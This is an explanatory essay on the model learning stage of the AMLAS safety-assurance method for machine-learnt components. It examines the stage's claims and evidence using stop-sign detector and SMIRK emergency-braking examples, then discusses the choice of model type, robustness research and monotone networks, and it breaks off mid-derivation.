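# Assuring the Model Learning Stage in AMLAS: What Arguments About Training Can Show About Safety

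## Safety cases, machine learning and the AMLAS method

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learnt component is safe enough to use in a larger system, such as a self-driving car or a hospital's diagnostic software. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) restates it for a journal with a worked example. Teams have applied it to software that recommends treatment for sepsis, to a wildfire alert system and to emergency braking. AMLAS is intended mainly for conventional models, such as networks that classify images, rather than generative systems such as large language models.

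The method has six stages, which cover a model's life from the first statement of what it must do to its use in the field. The fourth stage, model learning, covers training, and there developers must argue that they developed the model well and that this matters for safety.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Standards and regulations already require one in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards took a safety-case approach in the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to demonstrate that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also run an audited safety management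 system (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), so regulators will examine how the company works as well as the vehicle.

The argument starts from one broad claim, for example that a camera component for finding road signs meets its safety requirements in the places where the car will drive. No single test could establish this, so safety engineers split the claim into narrower ones until each can be supported by a test report, an inspection record or a proof. Under AMLAS, the broad claim divides into one about developing the component and one about deploying it in the car. The development claim divides again into the claim that the car's safety needs were correctly translated into measurable targets for the model and the claim that the model meets those targets.

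Every claim holds only within its stated context and assumptions. For instance, AMLAS assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole car identified the right safety requirements for the component. If they overlooked a hazard, the car can still be dangerous even if the component's safety case is flawless.

An argument of this kind can fail because the evidence is too weak for the claim directly above it. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), an automotive engineering paper, gives guidance on judging how far the evidence supports each claim. The argument can also fail when every narrow claim is true and well supported but the broad claim does not follow, because the narrow claims together leave something out. This second fault is harder to spot, and an argument about training can have both.

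Few safety cases are written from scratch. AMLAS provides an argument pattern for each stage, which is a reusable structure of claims with blanks for the details of a particular component. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

### Supervised learning

AMLAS mainly concerns supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples that each pair an input x with the correct label y. For a sign detector, x is an image, which at full HD resolution holds more than six million numbers, and y records what is in the image and where. A person usually creates the label by drawing a box around the sign and naming it. The theory rests on the assumption that some unknown function f gives the right label for every input. Training is a search for a function h that approximates f, using only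 the n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ).

The search needs a measure of error. A loss function ℓ gives each example a number that grows as the model's output departs from the label, and training tries to make the average small:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h_θ(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters, which are the numbers inside the model. A modest image detector has several million of them. The usual procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats the process many times. Developers do not set the parameters by hand, but they do set the hyperparameters or use an automatic search to pick them. Hyperparameters include the size of each shift (the learning rate), the number of passes through the examples and the number of layers in the network.

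The aim of training is generalisation, meaning good answers on inputs from outside the training set. A low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, because a large model can overfit, which means it fits the noise in those examples at the expense of new inputs. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, gives a medical example. Developers train a model to find anomalies in X-ray images, but most of the positive examples come from one hospital, whose name appears on the image. The model may end up detecting the name instead of the anomalies. Testing on new images might not expose the fault, because the name would predict the answer just as well on images from the same hospitals.

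Hawkins and colleagues recommend several standard defences against overfitting. In cross-validation, developers train the model repeatedly, leaving out a different slice of the data each time and scoring the model on that slice. In early stopping, they end training once further passes bring no real improvement. Both methods make generalisation more likely but do not guarantee it.

In conventional software, safety engineers can trace a requirement from the specification through the design to particular lines of code. They cannot do this with a trained network. Its specification is largely the data, and Adelard notes that tying a failure to particular numbers inside the model is often very difficult or meaningless. Engineers using AMLAS therefore collect evidence at every step that shaped the model.

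### The six stages and the three data sets

1. In safety assurance scoping, engineers describe the component, the system around it and the operating environment, and decide which of the system's safety requirements fall on the component.
2. In requirements assurance, they turn these into ML safety requirements, which are measurable conditions on the model's performance and robustness, and check that the translation keeps the original intent.
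3. In data management, they specify and gather the data, and check that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. In model learning, developers train a number of candidate models, test them, select one and argue that its development was sufficient.
5. In model verification, testers who are independent of the development work check the selected model on data that played no part in creating it, and sometimes add a mathematical proof about part of its behaviour.
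6. In model deployment, engineers install the model in the target system, test that it still meets its requirements there and plan how to monitor it in use.

The order is not rigid. If no candidate passes its tests, the team goes back to gather better data or to reconsider the requirements.

Stage three produces three separate data sets, and much of the later argument depends on who has access to which.

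| Data set | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | Creating models. One part is for training and another, the validation data, is for tuning | The developers |
| Internal test data | Testing candidate models | The development team, for testing only. It must play no part in creating a candidate |
| Verification data | Independent checking, once the developers judge a model ready for release | The verification team. The developers must not see it |

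The word "validation" is confusing here because machine-learning practitioners use it for the data on which they compare settings during development, while to a safety engineer it suggests a final check that the product does its job.

Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to look for realistic ways in which the model might fail, and to keep that data from the developers. One of their examples combines fog, rain, ice and full-beam headlights with a vehicle approaching on the wrong side of the road. Developers who saw that image could add it to the training set and produce a model that handles it, but nobody would then know whether the model could handle other scenes of the same kind. The guidance expects more separation between development and verification for more critical components, up to using different teams or organisations.

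### A stop-sign detector and an emergency brake

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a camera-based detector of stop signs for a self-driving car. The example is hypothetical and gives targets for the detector but no measured results. It is useful because it shows how engineers can derive the targets. They first ask how many missed signs per thousand miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and how many signs the car will pass. They then work out how far ahead the car must recognise a sign to stop comfortably, given its top speed and its braking in bad conditions. Since the camera takes many frames of each sign, it is acceptable for the detector to miss the sign in some of them.

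The detector must therefore meet three requirements. It must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's path. Its chance of reporting a nonexistent sign must stay below 1% in each frame, because a car that stops for no reason could be hit from behind. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures make sense only in the context of the wider system. At ten frames a second, a detector at the 1% limit would report a sign that isn't there about once every ten seconds, so the software that controls braking has to combine results from several frames.

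The example combines the three requirements for the model into a single score, mean average precision, and sets a minimum of 0.90. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the detector finds more of the real signs, reports fewer false ones and draws its boxes more accurately. The model must reach 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and with signs that are damaged or partly hidden. However, very accurate boxes can offset too many missed signs in a combined score. The developers therefore also have to show that a model scoring 0.90 meets the three original requirements, which the example does not do.

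SMIRK, by contrast, is a working demonstrator that brakes a car automatically when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group of Swedish companies and a research institute built it in an industry-grade driving simulator. The group published the software, the data and a complete AMLAS safety case, which contains all 34 documents and other items that the 2021 guidance prescribes. The group believes this was the first comprehensive use of the method by people other than its authors.

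When the system's radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present course and speed. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. A second network rejects images that differ too much from the training data, and a set of simple rules rejects physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The system brakes only if a detection passes both checks.

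Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK: missing a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, and braking for a harmless object ("ghost braking"), which the driver has no chance to counteract. Their targets for the detector include 93% accuracy within 80 metres, a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres, and false detections in no more than one image in a thousand. In 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian at most once. This last target limits misses in a row, which are the most likely to delay braking and which an average over single frames would not reveal.

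The group divided the simulator's eight pedestrian figures among its three data sets. The developers trained the model on images of a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual and a businessman. The internal tests used a casually dressed woman and a man in business casual. For verification, engineers from a company that had no part in developing the model used a businesswoman, a road worker and the only child among the eight figures.

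SMIRK is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line. Its makers insist that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Its test results are therefore weak evidence about real roads, but outsiders can inspect every link in the safety case, including the poor ones, something companies seldom allow with a commercial product.

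### Careful makers or a safe model?

In the fourth stage, the developers of either system claim that they chose a suitable type of model, set its parameters appropriately, followed a sound process and ended with a model that passed its internal tests. The test results are evidence about the model, but the rest is evidence about how people made it, which bears much less directly on safety. A record of the process can still reveal that developers tuned the model on its own test images, which would not be clear from the scores alone. Adelard argues that engineers can derive requirements for the training data and the learning algorithm from what the component must do, but that it is "challenging, if not impossible" to show that meeting those requirements is enough, because nobody understands sufficiently well how data and algorithm combine to produce a model's behaviour. A team could meet every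 requirement and still release a model that misses the child. The question for the learning stage is whether an argument about how developers trained a model supports the claim that the model is safe, or shows only that they were careful.

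## What the model learning stage asks developers to do and to claim

In the fourth stage of AMLAS, developers create a model, test it and complete an argument that its development was good enough (activities 10 to 12). They begin with the ML safety requirements from stage two, the development data and internal test data from stage three, and a blank argument pattern. They should finish with a trained model, its internal test results, a completed learning argument and a model development log, which records their key decisions and the reasons for them.

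### Creating and testing candidates

In activity 10, the developers choose a type of model and train several candidates of that type on the development data, usually with different hyperparameters. Hawkins and colleagues require them to justify every key decision in the log, including the choice of software library, and to record how each choice affected the model's performance or robustness. Performance here means a score such as accuracy, and robustness means how well the model copes with inputs that differ from its training data, for example because a road has flooded or a sensor has failed.

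In activity 11, the developers run the candidates on the internal test data and compare the results with the ML safety requirements. If several candidates pass, the team selects the one that best balances competing requirements, such as missing few stop signs and reporting few false ones. Under the 2021 guidance, developers test every candidate this way, whereas Paterson and colleagues describe sending a candidate for internal testing only once the team believes it is suitable for deployment.

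If the developers cannot produce a candidate that passes, they must go back to the data, the requirements or both. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that is less accurate than expected in internal tests. The team looks through the images the model got wrong, finds a higher failure rate in bright sunlight, and returns to stage three to collect more sunlit images.

Changing the data is often easier than changing the training, because it is seldom clear from a network's failure which setting to change. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), the survey from which AMLAS grew, found that patterns in a model's failures could guide the collection of new data, but that nobody had a comparable method for adjusting the model type or hyperparameters. Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking in the log for ideas about what to change.

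Developers need to take more care when they return to the requirements, because they might be tempted to lower a target they cannot reach. Suppose the best stop-sign detector scores 0.87 and the minimum is 0.90. Under stage two, the team could accept 0.87 only after showing that a detector with that score would still meet the three original requirements for missed signs, false reports and position. The learning argument contains no claim about whether a target changed or why, so a reviewer would have to compare versions of the requirements to find out.

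### The claims and their evidence

In activity 12, the developers fill in the argument pattern with the details of their own model. AMLAS patterns are diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of laying out safety cases. Each claim is labelled with G, for "goal", and a number whose first digit gives the stage. J marks a justification. The learning pattern has six claims (the numbering skips G4.4).

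| Label | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G4.1 | The development of the model is sufficient | G4.2 and G4.3 |
| G4.2 | The selected model meets the ML safety requirements on the internal test data | Internal test results, with justification J4.1 |
| G4.3 | The approach to developing the model is sufficient | G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 |
| G4.5 | The type of model is appropriate for meeting the ML safety requirements | Model development log |
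| G4.6 | The model parameters are appropriate for meeting them | Model development log |
| G4.7 | The development process is appropriate for meeting them | Model development log |

G4.2 rests on product evidence, meaning evidence about the finished model. A score alone does not establish that the model meets its requirements, so in J4.1 the developers must explain why the test results indicate that it does. For the stop-sign detector, they would use J4.1 to supply the missing link between the combined score and the three original requirements. They would also explain why the internal test images include enough fog, glare and damaged signs to make the score meaningful.

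G4.3 and the claims beneath it rest on process evidence, which is evidence about how people made the model. G4.5, for example, claims that the type of model is appropriate. In the stop-sign example, the developers pick YOLO, a widely used object detector, because other teams have used it successfully in self-driving cars. They write this reason in the log, and the log entry becomes the evidence for G4.5.

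The wording of G4.6 is less clear. An image detector has millions of parameters, so developers could not justify each one in a log. Hawkins and colleagues explain the claim in terms of parameters that the developers have "appropriately tuned", but the values developers tune by hand are mostly hyperparameters. Paterson and colleagues write of the parameters "obtained", which suggests the result of training. A workable reading is that the developers had good reasons for their hyperparameters and that training with those hyperparameters produced usable parameters.

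G4.7 covers the remaining decisions, including the changes from one iteration to the next, the model's architecture and the software tools.

The three lowest claims therefore all depend on a log that the developers write about their own work. If they wrote it carelessly, or made up the reasons afterwards, all three claims weaken. A check like those in stages two and three would help. In stage two, the team validates the requirements by expert review or simulation before arguing that they are sound, and in stage three it checks the data against written data requirements. Stage four has no equivalent check on the developers' decisions. Activity 11 tests the model, but a model can pass for reasons unrelated to those in the log.

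### What "sufficient" and "appropriate" mean

Developers claim less in this stage's argument than its objectives require. The third objective is to produce an argument that gives "a clear justification that the ML model meets the ML safety requirements", but the top claim, G4.1, is only that development was sufficient. A team can develop a model well and still produce one that fails its requirements, perhaps because the task is too hard for the available data. Only G4.2 concerns whether the model meets the requirements, and it is limited to the internal test data.

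It is also unclear what development has to be sufficient for. Hawkins and colleagues explain sufficiency in terms of whether the development activities were appropriate, and the evidence for this is the reasoning in the log. They set no threshold and require no comparison. They are more exact about data in stage three, where they acknowledge that good data cannot guarantee a model that meets its requirements, and developers claim only that the data is good enough to make such a model possible.

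Stage four could define "appropriate" the same way, so that an appropriate type of model is one that can meet the requirements. G4.5 would then add almost nothing to the argument. Once a YOLO model has passed the internal tests, the team already has the best available evidence that a YOLO model can pass them, and the log adds little to that evidence.

The instructions for activity 10 allow a stricter reading, because Hawkins and colleagues ask for the form of model that will be "most effective at satisfying" the requirements. To show this, the stop-sign team would have to train other kinds of detector on the same data and show that they missed more signs or reported more false ones than YOLO did. YOLO's record in other vehicles would not be enough. Two reviewers could each apply a different reading to the same log and reach opposite conclusions about G4.5 without misreading the guidance.

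In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V3* (2022), SASWG, a group of safety specialists, deliberately uses terms like "appropriate" so that the document applies across industries and development methods. A fixed threshold for road signs would be useless for sepsis treatment. In *2.3.2 Sufficiency of the learning process*, a page of practical guidance from York, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson likewise tell developers to apply "appropriate methods" to each activity. They name the properties the model should have but don't say how much of each is enough.

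Someone still has to decide what "appropriate" means for each component, and the learning pattern has no place to record that definition. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues show a simple remedy in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011). In their example, the top claim of a safety argument is that a hypothetical insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". They attach to this claim a definition of "adequately safe" and "routine use", which a reviewer can challenge. An AMLAS team could do the same for each use of "appropriate".

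The 2025 paper adds a test for decisions that developers make for reasons other than safety. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers will also consider cost and practicality, but ask them to show that these decisions "do not compromise" the ability to meet the safety requirements. This requires less than showing that a decision contributes to safety, and it is realistic because developers make many choices just to finish the work at reasonable cost.

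The stop-sign example shows how little such a test may add. The developers save time by further training a network that was already part of an autonomous truck's vision system. Their safety argument is that this shortcut should do no harm because the truck and the car encounter similar scenes. Even if that is right, it gives no positive reason to think the detector is safe. It may also be hard to establish. Ashmore and colleagues warned that reusing a network can carry its faults into the new system, and they listed ensuring that existing models are free of faults as an unsolved problem. The most direct check would be to train a second detector from scratch and compare the two, but that would use up the time saved. In practice, the team would probably rely on test results, which already appear under G4.2.

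### Where the learning argument attaches

The learning argument's position in the safety case limits how much its wording can matter. AMLAS attaches it at an assurance claim point, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2011 to address a common fault in safety cases. Engineers were mixing direct arguments that a hazard was under control with arguments that the evidence was trustworthy, and they tended to include anything that might bear on safety. The resulting safety cases were long and rambling, and reviewers could easily overlook the weak points.

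Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed splitting the case into a safety argument and a confidence argument. The safety argument would contain only claims with a direct role in controlling a hazard. The confidence argument would give the reasons for trusting the safety argument. An assurance claim point, drawn as a small black rectangle on a line of the diagram, marks an assertion in the safety argument that needs support from the confidence argument. The assertion may be that a set of narrow claims adds up to the broad one, that a test report supports the claim above it, or that a piece of background information is appropriate.

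In the insulin pump example, the pump's design documentation is background information of this kind, which the notation calls context. The argument may not be valid if the documentation does not match the real pump, so the confidence argument covers ways a mismatch could arise. One is that the word processor corrupted the file. The engineers reply that nobody has reported such a fault, and that tests of the real pump would probably expose an error in the document.

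To make a confidence argument in this scheme, engineers give grounds for believing the assertion, identify the remaining gaps in their knowledge (called assurance deficits), and explain why they can tolerate those gaps. They can tolerate a gap if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or if the rest of the safety case depends little on the point. They must also weigh the effort of closing a gap against the risk of leaving it open, because they could go on collecting evidence forever.

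In the requirements argument from stage two of AMLAS, developers make claim G2.2, that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements. They cite the model as context to identify which model the claim is about. An assurance claim point sits on the line between the claim and this context, and the learning argument attaches there. The argument about data attaches in the same way to the data sets cited as context for the claim.

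The direct support for G2.2 comes from a separate argument, which divides the claim into performance and robustness requirements, and then into individual requirements. For each requirement, the argument ends in claim G5.1, that the model meets that requirement. G5.1 belongs to the verification stage, where testers support it with results on the verification data, a mathematical proof or both. Hawkins and colleagues state that verification evidence demonstrates that the model meets its requirements, and add that assurance about the development process is also important, as it is for conventional software.

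If the developers deleted the learning argument, the safety case would lose reasons for trusting the model, but it would keep every step of the direct argument linking each of the car's hazards to the verification results. A good learning argument also cannot make up for a failed verification test. If the detector misses too many signs in fog, the claim about its performance in fog is false, even if the developers chose their hyperparameters sensibly.

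The internal test results under G4.2 fit oddly into a confidence argument because they measure the same requirements as verification does. AMLAS does not count them towards G5.1. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020), in which Picardi, Paterson and colleagues present an earlier version of the York method, no longer treats the internal test data as independent because the developers have used the results to decide what to change.

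The learning pattern is also incomplete by the standards of the 2011 paper. The developers give grounds for believing that the model is sound, but the pattern has no claims about the remaining gaps or why the team can accept them. Under the stage's third objective, the developers should explain their "tradeoffs, assumptions and uncertainties", but they can decide where. For the stop-sign detector, one gap would be the chance that the network carries an undiscovered fault from the truck. A full confidence argument would name this possibility and explain why such a fault is unlikely or why verification would catch it.

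The learning pattern also has no separate claim that the model in the log is the one that the testers verified. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues want engineers to show that an item of context is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, and that it is the right item. They list examining the wrong version of the system among the ways that testing can mislead, and a team that trains dozens of candidates could easily make this mistake. The team would have to add a claim about the model's identity or cover the point under G4.7.

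### How the claims took this form

Ashmore and colleagues divided the life of a model into four stages. They split one of these, model learning, into four activities: selecting a model type, training, choosing hyperparameters, and reusing an existing model (transfer learning). They started from four properties that a finished model should have, rather than asking whether each activity was appropriate.

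- A performant model scores well on measures that suit the system in which it will work.
- A robust model copes with inputs that differ from those in its training data.
- A reusable model has parts that can serve in other systems. A network trained to recognise faces, for instance, might help to detect a tired operator.
- An interpretable model gives people a means of analysing its outputs, such as the reasons for handing control back to a driver.

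The survey matched existing methods to these properties. Most addressed performance and robustness, and only a few addressed the other two. Five of the ten unsolved problems it listed for the learning stage came from the difficulty of bringing the operating context into learning, for example by choosing performance measures that reflect the conditions in which the system will run. This is a serious gap for a safety argument, because a decision can follow good machine-learning practice and still have no connection with the roads on which the car will drive.

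In the 2020 York patterns, Picardi and colleagues turned three of the properties into claims and left out reusability as less relevant to safety. They attached an assurance claim point to the model, as AMLAS does now, but the confidence argument behind it was meant to show that the model was performant, robust and interpretable. Each property was supported by claims about the work that secured it. For robustness, for example, developers would claim that training had made the model robust enough for real conditions, and that they had identified the situations in which it was not robust.

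One example concerns a camera with a scratched lens. The model is required to have an accuracy of at least 0.98 when the lens has a scratch of up to 1 mm. The developers add artificial scratches to their training images, then test the model on pictures taken in a laboratory through lenses they have physically scratched. They add the artificial scratches to meet a specific requirement, and the laboratory test measures whether this worked.

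The 2020 pattern's top claim, that the learning activities "ensure" the desired properties, is too strong because no training method can ensure that a network will work properly in real conditions.

The 2020 process also had assurance work running alongside development, preferably with some independence from it. This work included examining the development process and the log, so somebody other than the developers could have checked the reasons behind the model before those reasons were used as evidence. The three activities of AMLAS stage four do not include this step.

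The 2021 guidance moved performance and robustness out of the learning argument and made them compulsory kinds of ML safety requirement, which the team sets in stage two and independent testers check in stage five. Interpretability became a safety requirement only where the team can link it to a safety outcome. The learning argument now mostly covers the developers' decisions and makes the milder claim that these were appropriate. A team can truthfully make that claim more often than it can claim to have ensured robustness, but the pattern no longer requires anyone to connect a decision with the property it was supposed to produce. For example, a team could now log the artificial scratches under the general claim that the process was appropriate.

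In the 2019 survey, assurance was meant to establish that models were performant, robust, reusable and interpretable. In the 2025 paper, Paterson and colleagues mention the need for these four properties as one of the practicalities of development, and as the reason safety alone will not drive design decisions.

The claims have not changed since 2021. As of August 2026, the method's home page at York, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, mentioned no revised edition. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists AMLAS and a variant called AMLAS-r as separate methods.

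## Choosing the type of model and its architecture

Under G4.5, developers must show that the type of model is appropriate, where a type is a broad family such as decision trees, random forests or deep neural networks. Hawkins and colleagues also want the type to suit the project's other constraints, such as cost, and they let developers base the choice on expert knowledge and past practice. Architecture, meaning the internal structure of a model, falls under G4.7, but Ashmore and colleagues treat type, variant and structure as a single decision in their practical guidance. Treating them together suits a safety argument better, because some structures rule out particular errors that other structures of the same type allow.

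Developers can justify their choice of model on four grounds. A similar system may already use that type of model, or the type may suit the kind of data. People may be able to follow how the model reaches its outputs, or its structure may guarantee some property regardless of the training data.

### Precedent and transferred weights

The stop-sign team relied on precedent when it chose YOLO, which the SMIRK group also used. Precedent is easy to cite, and it shows that other engineers got this type of model to work on road images. Paterson and colleagues want the team to log YOLO's known problems as well as its benefits. They also warn that object detectors generalise poorly in open-ended settings such as public roads, a problem that a track record in other cars does not solve.

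The value of a precedent depends on how closely the old requirements match the new ones. Suppose the earlier cars used YOLO to find other vehicles, but the new detector must find a stop sign 80 metres away. With a 60-degree field of view, a 75 cm sign at that distance covers about 16 of the 1,920 pixels across an HD image. Developers usually shrink such images before training, and at 640 pixels across, the sign covers about five pixels and a car at the same distance about 12. YOLO could therefore have an excellent record with vehicles and still miss distant signs. The team could check for this by plotting missed signs against distance and testing whether a detector that takes larger images misses fewer.

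Transfer learning from the autonomous truck raises a similar problem. Developers can quickly tell from training records whether starting with the truck network's weights, instead of random ones, speeds up learning. But the claim that this does no harm depends on how similar the two vehicles' scenes are, and the example includes no measurement of that similarity.

A truck's camera may sit a metre or more higher than a car's, so it can see signs over the roofs of parked cars. If the new detector's misses cluster on signs that parked cars partly hide, the similarity argument is wrong about a difference that matters. The truck's weights need the same scrutiny that Paterson and colleagues give the training images, which came from Germany and from a different camera. They have the team remove signs that do not appear on British roads, and they compare the two cameras' performance and resolution.

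### Fit to the data

For images, Hawkins and colleagues point to deep neural networks, which can extract features from pixels and have identified objects in video frames. This kind of justification works well for ruling out bad choices. A decision tree splits the data on one input at a time, and the brightness of a single pixel is almost useless for determining whether a sign is present. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can detect a pattern in one corner that it learned in another.

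But the main alternatives to YOLO are deep networks too, so the team cannot use fit to the data to choose among them. Fit to the data also does not show that the chosen network has the benefit expected from its structure. Engineers could test for that benefit by placing the same sign at many positions in an image. If the detection rate varied a lot, the reason in the log would be wrong for this detector, even if it holds for this type of model in general.

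### Model type and behaviour in new conditions

Even after a model has passed its internal tests, its type could still matter if some types perform better than others in conditions that the test data did not contain.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to convolutional networks and transformers (networks that weigh every part of an input against every other part). They scored the models on held-out data like the training data, then on data from elsewhere, such as satellite pictures from later years or wildlife camera pictures from new places. After rescaling, the two scores followed a nearly straight line, with surprisingly little sign that the type of model changed the relationship. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the first score accounted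 for 99.7% of the variation in the score on a newly collected version. For 162 models of satellite images, it accounted for 98.4%.

Old methods and deep networks fell on the same line. Changing the hyperparameters, the training time or the amount of data only moved a model along the line. Accuracy still dropped in the new conditions, often substantially, but the test score predicted the drop, and the type of model hardly changed the prediction. If this held everywhere, developers could ignore the type of model and choose by test score.

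Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions to this pattern. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95%. The pattern also failed when they added a common kind of random noise to images. In transfer learning, models that started from weights trained on other photographs followed the usual line for satellite images but a different line for wildlife images. The stop-sign team therefore cannot assume that starting from the truck's weights will leave the line unchanged.

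Later work further weakened the case for this linear relationship. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can break or reverse it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per data set and searched for groups of images on which the trend reversed. In their chest X-ray data, the correlation between models' test scores and their scores on images from a new hospital system was 0.86 over all the new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about three-quarters of the total. On that subset, models with better test scores tended to do worse.

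Salaudeen and colleagues chose that subset because it reversed the trend, but they measured the correlation on models they had not used to choose the images. Random subsets kept the positive trend. The chosen images also included more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. The size of subsets that reverse the trend varies, and in a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest was about 6% of the data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports that the trend also fails for accuracy on the worst-served group when the link between the source of the data and its labels changes.

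A model's type might help predict behaviour that its test score does not. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared convolutional networks and transformers of nearly equal size and found that they were equally accurate but the transformers were more robust. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt scored higher on ordinary test images than DeiT3, a transformer with an up-to-date training recipe, but was less robust to changes such as a shift to cartoon style. ConvNeXt did better than older transformers of similar size, so the training recipe mattered as well as the type.

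*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey, reports that early claims for transformers often rested on comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. In fairer tests, convolutional networks matched or beat transformers against some deliberate attacks, and transformers lost far more accuracy under one kind of barely visible distortion. A model's weakness can also have a simpler cause than its type. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that one family of transformers was vulnerable to random noise mainly because of how developers had rescaled the input pixel values.

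This evidence comes mostly from classifiers that label whole images, so it applies only indirectly to detectors. It still suggests that "transformers are more robust" is too vague to support G4.5. Developers would need to name the disturbance, the exact architecture and the training recipe, and once they have, they might as well run the comparison on their own data.

### Models that people can follow

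Hawkins and colleagues suggest decision trees and random forests for medical prognosis, where both have given excellent results. When the data has few inputs, a clinician can follow the steps from a tree's inputs to its prediction and may notice that something is wrong. A random forest is much harder to check this way because it combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. Developers who choose a forest should base their argument on its accuracy, not its interpretability.

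Readable models help reviewers too. If a decision tree had learnt to use the name of a hospital as a shortcut, reviewers could see the split on that name in the tree.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Engineers often keep an opaque model and build a second, simpler one to explain its outputs. Rudin objects that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original model, nobody would need the original. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age. In her main example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

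The usual objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate, which could make them more dangerous. This objection is strong for images, because nobody can write a short list of readable rules over six million pixel values. The interpretable image networks that Rudin favours, which compare parts of a picture with stored examples, are much harder to check than a decision tree.

For patient records, the answer depends on what clinicians do with the explanation. Suppose that among 1,000 patients who will deteriorate, a tree misses 60 and a neural network misses 40. If clinicians catch none of the network's misses, the tree is safer only if they catch more than 20 of its misses. To find out whether they would, the team would have to show clinicians some of the tree's wrong predictions and count how many they overrule. Hawkins and colleagues suggest having experts evaluate a model's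 explanations during verification, but a clinician can understand an explanation and still accept a wrong prediction.

### Guarantees from the structure of the model

Hawkins and colleagues imagine a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from conditions such as temperature and rainfall. In tests at evenly spaced values, it is safe at all but three isolated points, and developers may have to gather more data around them. An ordinary network's structure doesn't prevent a sudden dip between two good values, but developers can choose a structure that does.

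Take a small network that predicts stopping distance from speed v and a list of other inputs z:

h(v, z) = c + Σⱼ aⱼ · σ(wⱼv + uⱼ·z + bⱼ)

Each term in the sum is one unit of the network. The activation function σ never decreases as its input grows, and training sets the remaining numbers. The developers now require every aⱼ and wⱼ to be zero or positive, for example by resetting any negative value to zero after each training step. The rate at which the prediction changes with speed is then

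∂h/∂v = Σⱼ aⱼ · wⱼ · σ′(wⱼv + uⱼ·z + bⱼ) ≥ 0

because no factor in the sum can be negative. With the other inputs held fixed, the model can never predict a shorter distance at a higher speed, even if half of its training labels were wrong. Such a model is called monotone. Deeper networks can have the same property, since a chain of non-decreasing functions is itself non-decreasing. The weights uⱼ can have either sign, which is useful for an input like temperature: roads are often most slippery near freezing, so the effect has no fixed direction.

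Unusually for a safety case, a reviewer can check this ground by inspecting the finished model to see whether the relevant weights are negative, without having to trust the development log.

The guarantee is narrow, though. Suppose a car takes one second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), it needs 60 metres to stop: 20 before braking and 40 while braking. A model with every wⱼ at zero and a constant output of 30 metres satisfies the monotone condition, but a car relying on that output would hit a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. The guarantee also does not cover factors missing from the model's inputs, such as worn brakes.

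Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, show how to turn a monotone model into one that never predicts too short a distance, and they name braking as a use. Engineers divide the range of speeds into cells. For a cell from s to t, they check that the prediction at s is at least the true distance d at t. For any speed v in the cell, it follows that

h(v) ≥ h(s) ≥ d(t) ≥ d(v)

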